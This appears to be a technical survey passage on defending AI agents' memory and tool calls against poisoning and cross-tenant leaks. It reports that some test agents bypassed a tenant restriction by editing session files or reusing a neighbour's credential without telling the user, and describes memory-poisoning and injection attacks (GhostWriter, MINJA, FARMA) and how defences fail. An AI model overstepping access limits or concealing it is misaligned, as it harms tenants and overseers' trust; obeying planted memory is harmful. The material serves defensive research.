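Dividing a store among tenants protects them only if the program opens the right part. Many services let the caller name the tenant in each request, then check that the caller has access to that tenant. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) argue that this standard method becomes unsafe when a language model fills in the name.

Let $p$ be the person for whom the agent acts, and $\mathcal{E}(p)$ the set of tenants that $p$'s credential covers. The service returns tenant $t$'s data if $t \in \mathcal{E}(p)$. In an ordinary program, the code determines $t$. An agent instead generates $t$ from its context window, where a web page, an email or a poisoned memory may influence the choice. One successful injection can then reach

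$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

even if the user is working with only one of those tenants. For someone with access to a single tenant, the union adds nothing and the ordinary check is enough. The danger lies with credentials that cover many tenants, such as those of regional managers or support staff.

The paper's title extends the idea of the confused deputy. A deputy is "stochastic" if it holds more authority than the current request needs, chooses how to use that authority by a process nobody can guarantee is correct, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing can estimate how often such a deputy chooses wrongly, but can't prove that it never will.

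Baig and colleagues therefore remove the tenant from the tool's arguments. The service reads the tenant from a credential signed by an identity provider, the system that handles logins. It then applies the filter in code the agent doesn't control.

Suppose a regional manager has access to the Harbour, Station and Park hotels and is working on Harbour. She asks for this week's reservations. An attacker has planted a note in the agent's memory saying that weekly reports must include Station's figures. If the tenant is an argument, the request goes as follows:

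1. The model reads the request and the note, then calls `get_reservations` twice, first with Harbour as the hotel and then with Station.
2. The server checks the manager's credential and finds both hotels on her list.
3. It filters the database by the hotel in each call and returns the rows.
4. Station's bookings enter the context window and the report, and $W$ may store them in memory that Harbour's staff share.

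Every check in this sequence works as its designers intended. If the credential determines the tenant, the same request goes differently:

1. When the session starts, the identity provider issues a signed token that names only Harbour.
2. The model reads the same request and note, but `get_reservations` has no argument for a hotel, so it can only ask for reservations.
3. The server verifies the signature, takes Harbour from the token and returns Harbour's rows.
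4. If the model adds a hotel argument anyway, the server refuses the call.

The note is still in memory and may mislead the agent in other ways, but it can't make this tool return Station's bookings.

This protection depends on the token listing only one hotel. In the hotel-management system Baig and colleagues deployed, a token lists every hotel the user may access, and their formal security goal only requires the agent to stay within that list. But in their experiment, they limited each session to one hotel. To get the protection they measured, an operator must issue credentials for one tenant at a time or otherwise fix the tenant for each session in a way the model can't change.

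### What the tests measured

The experiment had 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user had access to three hotels and was working on one. In some trials, she said she was preparing a comparison and asked for another hotel's figures. In others, the agent received an obvious injection, either a fake system directive or hostile text in a guest's booking note. A third design kept the hotel argument but added an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. The researchers used the server's log, not the agent's account, to decide whether another hotel's data had reached the agent. The table shows how often it did.

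| Model | Comparison, hotel argument | Comparison, no hotel argument | Comparison, argument plus instruction | Injection, hotel argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested | 18 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested | 27 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 30 |
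| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 | 46 of 132 |

The 26 disclosures in the first column are not clearly harmful, since the manager asked for the data herself and had the right to see it. They show that the server will return data for any hotel on her list that the agent names. The injections are better evidence of hostile steering, and their results depended entirely on the model.

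When the tool had no hotel argument, it never returned another hotel's data in response to a call naming that hotel, although at least 24 of the 56 agents visibly tried to get such data. All 12 disclosures in this condition came from agents that bypassed the tool. Baig and colleagues also report no disclosures in 108 injection trials under the two alternative designs. These trials add little evidence because they used only Claude and GPT-5.6, which had ignored the same injections when the hotel argument was available.

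The added instruction worked well on Claude, but the researchers didn't test it on the models that had obeyed the injections. The instruction is also just more text in the context window, competing with whatever the attacker has put there.

The study covers one system, and three of its four authors work for the company that runs it. It measures whether agents read other tenants' data, not whether poisoned memory spreads, but its reasoning applies directly to memory. If a memory-search tool takes a user's name as an argument, a poisoned note can contain instructions to search a colleague's memories or to save the next note among them.

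### Workspaces and tool accounts

The 12 agents that got around the missing argument could run commands on their machine, and the test kept each session's hotel in an ordinary file that they could edit. Five agents wrote a new file naming the other hotel, and seven changed the file they had been given. None of them told the user. The researchers' first detector caught only the five that wrote a new file, because it looked for unfamiliar file paths.

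The ability to run commands made it possible for an agent to obtain another hotel's data but didn't determine whether it would. In a controlled comparison, Claude obtained none in 15 trials with that ability and none in 15 without it.

A signature prevents an agent from editing its credential unnoticed. The deployed server rejected all seven kinds of invalid credentials that the researchers tried, including missing and altered ones. But some agents in the experiment had instead used a neighbouring session's credential file, which they found in a common directory, and the log attributed their actions to the session that owned the file. A signature alone wouldn't prevent this, because a copied token is still valid.

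Closing that path requires a separate workspace for each session and credentials stored where the agent can't read them. Separate workspaces also keep one tenant's agent away from another tenant's memory files and skills. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) lists shared files among the ways hostile content can persist across tools, sessions and agents. The boundary has to cover network access too, as shown by the supposedly separate containers that could read each other's files over a default network.

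Separate workspaces don't block the path between tenants through an outside service that both tenants' agents can log into, such as a shared mailbox. Separate accounts close this path, provided each account can access only its own tenant's data.

The hotel system doesn't fully meet that condition. Baig and colleagues describe applying the tenant filter in either the database or the application. If the database applies it, code that bypasses the tool gets an error. The deployed system applies it in the application, and its database account can read everything, so code that bypasses the filter can get every tenant's data.

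Two further gaps can arise even when the agent uses the tools as intended:

- A filter on one table doesn't filter the tables a query joins to it. In the hotel database, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of rows did, because the hotels share a register of returning guests. A query for one hotel's bookings could therefore return names and phone numbers that another hotel had recorded.
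- Programs often keep database connections open and reuse them. If a connection retains the last tenant's setting, the next caller gets that tenant's data from a query that looks correct. The hotel system avoids this by opening a new connection for each request. That took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, although part of the delay came from the private network link used in the test.

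### Sharing some memory on purpose

Full isolation stops an agent from applying what it learned with one user to another, so it must solve the same problem again for each user. Agents navigated the web slightly better with ShareMem's shared procedures, and they completed fewer Slack tasks after Patlan and colleagues divided MURMUR's transcript. Nagaraja and colleagues expect that giving each robot a private memory would close the last path in their system but make the robots worse at coordinating, though they didn't test this.

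Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed Collaborative Memory in 2025. According to *AIM*, it has both a private store and a shared store, and represents permissions as bipartite graphs. A bipartite graph has two groups of points, here users and agents, with lines only between the groups. Each line means that the user may work with that agent.

Suppose Ana is allowed to use a coding agent and a payroll agent, while Ben is allowed to use only the coding agent. Ana's preferences stay in the private store. A lesson about the company's test software can go into the shared store, where the coding agent can reuse it for Ben. A lesson from payroll work should not reach him, even through the coding agent. The system can withhold it because no line connects Ben to the payroll agent. If Ben changes jobs, an administrator can change the lines without rewriting the memories.

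This arrangement keeps some of the benefits of sharing, but a false lesson in the shared store can still reach everyone with access to it. The system therefore needs a check before an entry moves from the private store to the shared one.

A boundary around each user can also be too wide. *Who Remembers What?* tests a memory system that can limit an entry to one user working with one particular agent. A user asked one agent to keep a work codename, a server name and a ticket prefix to itself. When the system could set the narrower limit, some of this information appeared in the memory shown to the user's other agents in 22% of personal tasks, compared with 95% when it couldn't. The system can also pass a general lesson to a different user who works with a different agent.

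AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, depending on the work, and allowing access across a boundary only with explicit permission. It permits shared memory if someone has designed and authorised it. For example, a support service might store preferences separately for each user and current cases separately for each team, while letting every support agent read the same product information.

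In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory, each part of the store has a path, such as `/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences`. The system replaces `{actorId}` with the user's identifier when the agent makes a call. Separate access rules limit which paths the agent's role may use. If one agent serves every user, its role may need access to all of their paths, and the separation between users depends on the identifier. Like the hotel argument, the identifier has to come from the authenticated session, not from the model.

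AWS also advises operators to set alarms for attempts to read across a boundary and to test the boundary with simulated poisoning, but it reports no results from such tests. Unit 42 found overly broad default permissions in AgentCore, which shows why AWS's advice to give each role only the access it needs matters in practice.

### Poison inside the boundary

Isolation can't protect people who share a store on purpose from each other's records. If a company's analysts share one memory and an attacker takes over a junior analyst's account, the attacker's record can reach her colleagues even when every layer described here works correctly. An honest analyst's definition of "last year" can spread the same way to colleagues who use the term differently. Smaller groups limit the damage but reduce what people can learn from each other. Even a store with one user can be poisoned by a web page that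 she asks the agent to read.

Isolation also can't stop poison from a source that all tenants read, such as a public website, a supplier's manual or the operator's product information. Gaire and colleagues warn about reused tool registries as well, the catalogues from which agents get tools and their descriptions. The operator can make a common source read-only so that tenants can't poison each other through it, but a hostile edit by its owner or a supplier still reaches them all.

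Each tenant's agent may save the same false fact in its own store, as happens when many people click the same "Summarize with AI" button. Nothing crosses a tenant boundary, so an alarm for cross-tenant access doesn't go off. Removing the entry from one store leaves it in the others. Strict isolation can also make the common cause harder to find, because an investigator who is allowed to look at only one tenant's memory can't see that the others contain the same entry.

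## Validating the integrity of stored and retrieved context

People who share a memory on purpose can still mislead each other through it, so an operator also needs to check the entries. For example, before the expenses agent relies on the note that gives a wrong bank account for the Lyon office, the operator should check whether anyone has altered the note since the agent stored it, whether its author was entitled to set a payment account, and whether the account number is correct and applies to this claim.

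Stored context can satisfy one of these questions and fail another. A note can be unaltered but come from a stranger, and a finance manager who is entitled to set the account can mistype it. A correct record can also be wrong for the task, as the hospital analyst's 12-month filter was for a colleague who meant the calendar year. Because "integrity" can refer to any of these properties, a claim that a product protects memory integrity is hard to interpret without knowing what the product checks.

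### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value computed from a text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash, so comparing the text's current hash with a stored one exposes tampering, unless the attacker can replace the stored hash too. The hash doesn't identify who wrote the text.

A signature made with a secret key goes further. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, proposes a server that holds a key $K$ and computes a tag for every entry the agent writes:

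$$\tau_i = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{content}_i \parallel \text{session}_i \parallel \text{time}_i)$$

HMAC is a standard way to compute a keyed fingerprint, and $\parallel$ joins the fields. When the agent searches its memory, it considers only entries with valid tags. Someone who breaks into the database but doesn't have $K$ can't add an entry that the agent will use, or edit an existing one without being detected.

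Sharma tested this on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. False policies that the attacker wrote directly into the database succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without a defence, and never with the tags. A filter that looked for suspicious keywords and unusual text barely helped, as the attack still succeeded 87% to 100% of the time.

The tags made no difference when the attacker had an ordinary account and got the false policy into memory through the agent, and the attack's success rate stayed between 93% and 100%. MINJA, hostile web pages and the "Summarize with AI" buttons all use this route. The agent's server signs the poisoned entry like any other, and the entry passes the check because it is unaltered and comes from an authorised writer, the agent. The tag covers the session, which helps an investigator find the account behind the entry,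 but the server doesn't check whether that account's owner is allowed to set company policy.

Someone with access to the database could also copy an old entry and its tag. The copy would pass validation, even if it contained an approval limit that a manager had since lowered. Replacing the key would block such copies, but it would also invalidate every other earlier entry. Sharma recommends a new key every 30 to 90 days and accepts the loss of history. An operator who wanted to keep the history would have to sign the old entries again, including any poisoned ones.

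### Checks before the agent stores an entry

The simplest check is a schema, a fixed format that every entry must fit. A payment record might need an employee, an account number, a source and an expiry date. The schema keeps out free-form instructions such as "always forward invoices to this address", but it still accepts a false account number in the right format. The system can also use fixed rules to compare a new entry with what the store already contains. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes SSGM, a framework that rejects updates that violate preset consistency rules. Such a rule might block a sudden tenfold increase in an approval limit.

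A source rule specifies who may write each kind of entry. For example, only the payroll system may set an account, and only a manager may change a limit. Checking whether the author was allowed to write an entry requires no judgement about its wording. The program has to take the source from the login or the tool call, because any web page can include text that falsely names the finance department as its source.

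An entry that fails the source rule may still be useful, so the operator can quarantine it instead of deleting it. The person who supplied it can use it, but nobody else's agent can retrieve it until a reviewer approves it. This check suits entries moving from a private store to a shared one, but it requires a reviewer with the time and knowledge to judge each entry.

The agent can also ask the user to confirm what it is about to store. That would probably expose many of the false preferences in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, because people know their own preferences. Users are less able to judge whether a supplier's new account number is correct, and someone who gets 20 confirmation requests a day may stop reading them.

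Some systems use a language model instead of a person to judge each entry, or to rewrite it as SSI does. *When Agents Remember Too Much* combines model judges with fixed arithmetic in a defence called AM-Sentry. The paper also describes an attack, GhostWriter, in which an email or calendar invitation contains a false statement, such as a new email address for a colleague. The agent saves the address and later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four language models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content. The activation rate averaged about 60%, but this appears to count only cases where the agent had retrieved the content.

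AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness. At the lowest, one model decides whether an entry is likely to be useful. At the middle level, a model gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1: its origin $o$, the reliability of its information $r$, its type $t$ and its future usefulness $u$. The program then computes

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1 - o)$$

and stores the entry only if the usefulness score $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. Instructions have a type score of 1.0, contact details 0.1 and facts 0.

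An instruction in an untrusted email gets $V$ = 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the program rejects it. A new address for a colleague, in the same email, gets $V$ = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential but completely unreliable, $U$ is 0.6 and the program stores it. The program would therefore store the paper's own example of an attack, unless the model scored it as something other than a contact detail. The low weight for facts also looks wrong because false facts succeeded more often than planted instructions in tests by Li and colleagues.

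The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects any entry that a model flags as potentially changing the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and a second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. This is more likely to stop the false address. But a genuine change of address also redirects mail, and a model that sees only the email may be unable to tell the two apart, so the stricter check may also make the agent miss real updates.

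To measure how much AM-Sentry reduces agents' usefulness, the researchers simulated a five-day working week of emails and meetings and tested whether agents could recall and use facts from it, including facts that had changed, such as an extended deadline. They conclude that AM-Sentry dramatically reduces GhostWriter's success with minimal loss of usefulness. The loss could be greater in a job such as purchasing, where important changes often arrive from outside the company.

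### Checks when the agent reads an entry

A check at retrieval can compare a stored entry with the current request, which isn't known when the agent stores the entry. AM-Sentry adds an optional check of this kind, in which a model drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, contain directives from an untrusted source, or contain outsiders' claims that the model can't verify.

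A program can check an entry's expiry and scope without a model if the entry has fields for them. Suppose a manager raises the approval limit to €5,000 until 31 March for staff at a trade fair. If the date and group are stored with the limit, the program can ignore the entry in April or for an employee who did not attend. The same method could limit the analyst's date filter to rolling 12-month reports. However, somebody has to fill in the fields correctly, and people rarely state the limits of what they say. Models often miss those limits too, as the overbroad notes in Liang and colleagues' tests showed.

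A system can also learn from experience which entries have stopped being reliable. *MemGuard* (2026) keeps evidence with each record of past work, including a verifier's verdict, a confidence score, how often the agent has used the record, and links to conflicting records. It uses this evidence to rank, merge and retire records. On four benchmarks of terminal, programming and web tasks, it beat the strongest earlier memory method by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Verifying each record only once also helped, but less. These gains are in ordinary task success, so they don't show how well the method would withstand an attack.

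### Agreement between records

A single memory entry may look harmless but still lead to a harmful action in a particular situation. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries. The paper's own defence compares the actions that different records would lead the agent to take.

Suppose an employee claims €430 for a hotel and the agent retrieves four records. In three of them, the agent looked up the employee's account in the payroll system. In the fourth, it took the account from the attacker's note. A-MemGuard then works as follows:

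1. The model considers each record separately and explains in free text how it would use that record to handle the claim.
2. It reduces each explanation to a chain of things and relations, such as "claim, from employee, with payroll account, receives payment".
3. A scoring function measures how far each chain lies from the others, and the program drops any record whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. The program stores the rejected chain in a separate memory of "lessons".
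5. The agent drafts a plan from the remaining records. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider it.

With $M_r$ for the retrieved records, $\hat\rho_i$ for the chain from record $m_i$, $\hat P$ for all the chains and $\tau$ for the threshold, the agent keeps

$$M_{\text{val}} = \{\, m_i \in M_r : S_{\text{div}}(\hat\rho_i, \hat P) \le \tau \,\}$$

Wei and colleagues tested the defence against AgentPoison on EHRAgent and on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They used two older models and two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. The table shows how often the attack achieved its final aim and how often the agent answered normal questions correctly.

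| Agent, model and retrieval | Attack success, undefended | With A-MemGuard | Normal accuracy, undefended | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| EHRAgent, Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| EHRAgent, Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.0% | 23.3% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
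| StrategyQA, Llama 8B, DPR | 48.1% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 66.0% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 28.2% | 18.0% | 71.1% | 77.3% |
| StrategyQA, Llama 8B, REALM | 53.8% | 34.4% | 59.5% | 54.2% |

*A-MemGuard* claims in its abstract that its defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches the retrieval stage on EHRAgent, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but not the final outcomes in the table. Removing the poisoned record evidently doesn't always restore the right answer. On MMLU questions, the defence cut MINJA's success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with the Llama model.

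The defence worked better when it had more records to compare. In one EHRAgent setting, raising the number of retrieved records from two to eight cut the attack's final success rate from 42% to 4%. The model has to reason through each record separately, so retrieving more records also increases the computation needed for every request.

Wei and colleagues assume that most records are benign. MemoryGraft's poisoned records made up nearly half of what the agent retrieved, so an attacker may need only a little more to gain a majority. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard copes with MemoryGraft but fails against FARMA, an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. Under its rules, A-MemGuard would then treat the honest record as the outlier and store the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

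Large numbers of forged entries may still leave other traces. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for coordinated attacks in the entries' metadata as well as their content, on the grounds that coordination shows in the metadata.

Honest disagreement among users can also lead A-MemGuard to discard valid records. If most analysts at the hospital count by calendar year, the record of a 12-month count is the outlier, and A-MemGuard may drop it even when the current user wants that count. In tests by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), A-MemGuard wrongly blocked 8 of 10 legitimate regulatory documents and caught only 7 of 14 poisoned ones, which were false instructions written to look like company policy.

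Those numbers are small, and Ahad and colleagues may not have tested the same mechanism. They describe A-MemGuard as calibrated to explicit hostile wording, whereas Wei and colleagues compare chains of reasoning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes A-MemGuard as a rule that several sources must agree before the agent stores anything. Sharma's version compares the agent's answer with the one it gives without memory, and returns the memory-free answer if the two conflict. With this version, only 3.8% of attacks succeeded in 450 trials, but the questions concerned a fictional company, so the agent couldn't answer them correctly without memory.

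A-MemGuard also needs records that contain or imply some reasoning, so it doesn't suit a memory of plain facts, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* points out. If the store contains one email address for a colleague, A-MemGuard has nothing to compare it with.

### Labels that travel with the text

Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, avoids judging the content at all. Every piece of text gets an integrity label, and a program carries the label along whenever the agent copies or transforms the text. In the simplest version there are two labels, with untrusted ranking below trusted. If the agent derives a text $y$ from sources $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

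$$\ell(y) = \min\{\ell(x_1), \dots, \ell(x_n)\}$$

A derived text is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source. A policy states what the agent may do with text under each trust label. Usually, the agent may read untrusted text and use it in answers, but may not take actions with serious consequences based on it, such as payments, deletions or changes to shared rules.

The label has to survive every step between a web page and a payment:

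1. An employee asks the expenses agent to read a hotel's page about invoices. The page contains a false line stating that reimbursements for company guests now go to a new account. The program labels her request trusted and the page untrusted.
2. The model writes a summary. It has read both the request and the page, so the summary is untrusted, however sensible it looks.
3. $W$ stores the summary with its label, in a field that the model can't edit.
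4. Three weeks later, a colleague claims for a stay at the same hotel. $R$ returns the summary along with a trusted payroll record. Once the model has read both, whatever it writes is untrusted.
5. The model proposes a transfer to the new account. The program blocks it, or asks someone with the authority to approve it.

The program can make this decision without recognising the attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. But the label doesn't show whether the page is accurate, so the program would also have stopped the payment if the model had proposed the colleague's correct payroll account in step 5. Because each job may store more untrusted text, a shared memory could end up with few entries that an agent can act on.

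In a better design, the payment tool reads the account number directly from the payroll record, so the model never supplies it. The hotel system similarly had the server determine the tenant instead of the model. An operator can also let a person or a fixed check raise an entry's label, such as after payroll staff confirm the account. The model must not be able to raise a label itself, because the untrusted text could cause it to do so.

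FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues published in 2025, applies such labels to AI agents. Ahad and colleagues report that it stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tests. But FIDES keeps the labels in the state of the running session, so the label in the example would disappear between steps 3 and 4. The next session would then treat the summary like any other stored text.

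Ahad and colleagues tried to measure this loss by testing 22 of their false policies on five small open models, for a total of 110 pairs. FIDES blocked the attack in 108 pairs during the first session. Ahad and colleagues report that the label was lost by the second session in 101 pairs, and the attack succeeded in all 101. But the label was missing from the database in all 110 pairs, so 101 is really the number of successful attacks. In the other nine, the attack did no harm in either session. The experiment confirms a limit of FIDES, which Costa and colleagues did not design to protect memory between sessions.

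The proposed fix, Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control (MP-IFC), requires two changes to the code. When someone uploads a document from outside, the program stores the label "external" beside it in the database. When the agent retrieves a document with that label, a pattern search deletes instructions to include a particular field or identifier. In the second session, MP-IFC blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, or 98 of 101 excluding the nine harmless pairs.

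Another result in the same preprint is much less favourable. In 55 further demonstrations, the label always survived, but MP-IFC blocked only 38 attacks. It stopped all 24 on financial data. On health records, it stopped 13 of 15 with two of the models, but only 1 of 16 with gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-7B. Ahad and colleagues suggest that these larger models infer the forbidden identifiers from clinical terms in earlier reports. But Mistral-7B is about the same size as the two models that the defence protected, so size can't be the whole explanation. The two results are also hard to reconcile, since the 110 pairs used the same five models.

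MP-IFC implements only part of information-flow control. It edits text instead of restricting actions, so an attacker can reword the instruction to avoid the pattern. It also lacks the rule for derived texts. If an agent summarises an external document, the summary gets an internal label and can carry the attacker's content back into memory as the organisation's own. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. In the web-page example, MP-IFC would stop tracking the page at step 2.

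### What SMSR's certificate guarantees

Since signatures don't stop an attacker with an ordinary account, SMSR has a second component that limits the influence of signed but false entries. For each request, the program retrieves $m$ = 20 candidate entries instead of the usual few. The model then answers the request five times, each time from a new random draw of $k$ = 5 candidates. A judge model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the program returns an answer from the most common class.

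One bad entry can affect only the draws that include it. If $t$ of the $m$ candidates are bad, a draw contains none of them with probability

$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \bigg/ \binom{m}{k}$$

With one bad entry among 20, $p$ is 15/20 = 0.75. Sharma then assumes the worst, that every draw with a bad entry produces a malicious answer. The probability that at least three of the five answers are malicious is at most

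$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{5-i}$$

which comes to 10.4%. Sharma calls this bound a certificate because it follows from the sampling and not from the wording of any particular attack.

| Bad entries among 20 candidates | Draws that include one | Most that can go wrong | Candidates needed for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 39 |
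| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 57 |

The guarantee holds only if the key remains secret, every write passes through the signing server, the judge classifies answers correctly, and draws without a bad entry never produce a malicious answer. Most importantly, the operator has to know the largest number of bad entries that can be among the candidates. MINJA routinely leaves several poisoned records in the store, and with three among the 20 candidates, the certificate allows more than two thirds of requests to go wrong. Sharma suggests capping how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates. An attacker could get around the cap by using several accounts and around the duplicate check by varying the wording.

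The bound also applies to each request separately. If ten employees ask about the same poisoned policy and the program makes a new draw each time, the worst-case chance that at least one gets a malicious answer is about two thirds.

The proof also does not match the algorithm. The proof covers cases where at least three of five answers are malicious, but the algorithm picks the most common of three classes. Two malicious answers, two neutral ones and one correct one would produce a tie, which the paper gives no rule for breaking. If ties went to the attacker, the limit for one bad entry could rise to about 37%. Requiring at least three matching verdicts, and otherwise declining to answer, would restore the 10.4% limit.

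Attacks with one bad entry among about 20 candidates succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, which was within the bound. With only ten legitimate entries in the store, the rate was 37.8%, below the bound of 41.5%. Sharma did not test two or three bad entries among 20 candidates. In a more realistic test, the attacker talked to the agent and the agent wrote the poisoned entry itself. This attack succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials without the second component and in 5.3% with it.

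The program has to count verdicts instead of identically worded answers. Honest answers tend to vary in phrasing, so two malicious answers that repeat the same false figure can outvote three honest ones. In a single run of the 15 questions, 93.3% of attacks succeeded when the program counted identical answers, compared with 13.3% when it counted verdicts on the same answers.

The judge is the hardest part to reproduce in a real service. Each test question came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one. A company's agent has no such answers for its staff's questions, and a judge that could recognise a false company policy could reject it without a vote. A practical judge might only group the answers that agree. The sampling would still limit the influence of one bad entry, but nobody has measured how well such a judge would work here.

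The second component also makes ten model calls per request instead of one. It lowered accuracy on normal questions from 90% to 85%, because a random draw can leave out the entry that contains the answer.

Sharma also argues that no filter that looks only at an entry's content can give a comparable guarantee, because an attacker can always write a false entry that is fluent and relevant. The proof assumes that the filter accepts text that is relevant enough, as any useful filter must. Fei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about forged bills.

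## Evaluating intent before an action runs

If no filter can reject every false entry that is fluent and relevant, some poisoned records will reach the context window. But before an agent pays, deletes or sends anything, the model must propose a specific tool call. Intent evaluation compares that call with the declared goal and can block it before it runs.

### From a proposed call to a decision

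Suppose a Lyon employee asks the expenses agent to refund €430 for a hotel. The check would go as follows:

1. Before the agent retrieves any memories, the program writes down the declared goal. It takes the ban on unverified accounts from the operator's settings, the €500 approval limit from the client company's settings, and the claim from the message the employee sent while logged in.
2. The agent retrieves its memories, works on the claim and proposes a transfer, with an amount, an account number and a reference. The program holds the call.
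3. A judge compares the call and its arguments with the written goal. The judge can be a set of fixed rules, a language model or a combination. It decides whether the call serves the goal and whether it stays within what the operator and the company have authorised.
4. The program runs the call, asks a person about it or blocks it.

A call can pass one half of the test in step 3 and fail the other. Paying a valid claim of €2,300 serves the goal, but the agent has no authority to pay it until a manager approves. A €430 transfer for a claim nobody made is below the approval limit but serves no one's request.

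The judge needs to see the tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name, because "transfer money" fits the goal of refunding a hotel no matter who receives the money. The program also has to run the exact call that the judge checked. If the model writes the call again after the check, it reads the poisoned context again and may produce a different call.

The choice in step 4 depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A draft email can go ahead, since someone can still delete it. A doubtful payment should wait for a person who knows the relevant fact, such as payroll staff if the doubt concerns the account number. An agent that runs on a timer overnight has nobody to ask, so it has to leave doubtful actions until the morning.

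### Keeping the reference statement out of the context

A judge that infers the goal from the agent's context window reads the same poisoned content as the agent. If a stored note redirects hotel refunds to a new account, the judge may treat the note as part of the goal and conclude that the transfer complies. Progent failed in this way when it read a compaction summary instead of the user's own words.

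The program should therefore set the reference statement before retrieval and store it where neither the model nor its tools can change it. If the employee corrects her claim halfway through, the correction has to come from her authenticated session. The judge still has to read some untrusted text, such as the arguments of the call, so a language model acting as judge can still be manipulated, even though that text can't change the statement it judges against.

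A user's request is only part of that standard. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, propose that each agent should also have an Intent Profile, a structured statement of what its owners deployed it to do. A language model extracts the profile from three sources: organisational policy $O$, the role the agent fills $R$, and the developer's configuration $D$. If they conflict, the order of precedence is

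$$O \succ R \succ D$$

A lower source can fill a gap that a higher one leaves, but it can't permit what a higher one prohibits. The finished profile lists the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, the conditions for using each tool, the data it may use and the behaviour it must avoid. Copty and colleagues treat the user's request, tool results and the agent's memory as untrusted, so none of them can alter the profile. However, they assume that the policies and configuration are genuine.

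With $P$ for the profile, $a_t$ for what the agent does at step $t$ and $h_t$ for the context at that point, let $C(a_t, h_t, P)$ equal 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't. A run $\tau$ has drifted if it contains even one inconsistent step:

$$\text{Drift}(\tau, P) \iff \exists\, t : C(a_t, h_t, P) = 0$$

On this definition, reading a hostile instruction is not drift. The agent drifts only if it then does something the profile rules out.

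The profile matters most when an action serves the user's request but exceeds the agent's purpose. Suppose the employee asks the expenses agent which of her colleagues stayed at the same Lyon hotel last weekend. The agent has permission to read hotel invoices, and looking them up would answer her question. A judge given only her request would allow it. But the company deployed the agent to refund claims, and telling employees where their colleagues stayed falls outside that purpose.

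Conversely, a judge given only the agent's profile may treat a refund to somebody who never asked for one as normal, because paying hotel refunds is the agent's job. A shared service needs both the profile, which sets the limits, and the current user's request, which determines what the agent should do within them.

### What the Intent Profile improved

Copty and colleagues tested the profile at two points in an agent's work, using a different detector at each. Their pre-execution detector reads the request and its context before the agent starts, and assigns the request to one of four classes. A benign request fits the profile, while an out-of-scope request doesn't, although the user means no harm. In an abusive request, the user deliberately tries to use the agent for something else, and in a malicious one, the user's aim is an explicit attack.

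The researchers generated 1,000 test cases for 35 agents and kept 887 after automatic checks. A manual review of 100 found 98 correctly labelled. The detector, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught. Its average F1 over the four classes was 79% with the profile, 45% with the same policies and configuration in their original form, and 43% with neither. Much of the gain came from out-of-scope requests, which the detector mostly misclassified as benign when given the original documents. Its F1 for these requests was 8% with the original documents and 76% with the profile.

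Giving the detector more information barely helped until that information had a clear structure. Part of the gain may come from the benchmark's design, though, because the researchers also assigned its labels by comparing an action with an agent's profile. Real policies would probably be longer and less consistent than the short synthetic summaries in these tests.

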